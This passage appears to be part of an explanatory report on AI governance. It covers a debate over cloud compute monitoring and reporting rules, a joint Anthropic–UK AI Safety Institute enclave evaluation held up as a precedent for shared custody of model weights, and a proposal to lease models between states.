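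Lu sees monitoring of AI computing as a revival of the same debate. She thinks a government may lawfully ask cloud companies for objective figures, such as how much processing power a customer used and for how long, but she objects to rules that would force them to look inside a customer's work. She thinks a draft US rule of January 2024 came close to this because it asked cloud companies to report foreign customers' training runs based on what the resulting model might be able to do, without explaining how the companies would find that out.

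### Has anyone tried shared custody?

No developer or government appears to have publicly adopted shared custody of a frontier model's weights. The nearest precedent is the enclave test that Anthropic ran with the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* presents it as proof that a company and a government body can negotiate and enforce joint control of an evaluation. The institute could choose its own inputs instead of relying on Anthropic's data. But the two sides shared control of only that test, and Anthropic still had its own copy of the model.

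The Future of Life Institute suggested in 2023 that its leasing prototype could develop into an arrangement between states. The United States might lease advanced models to its allies, whose data would stay private. One country would then control the keys to a model that several countries used.
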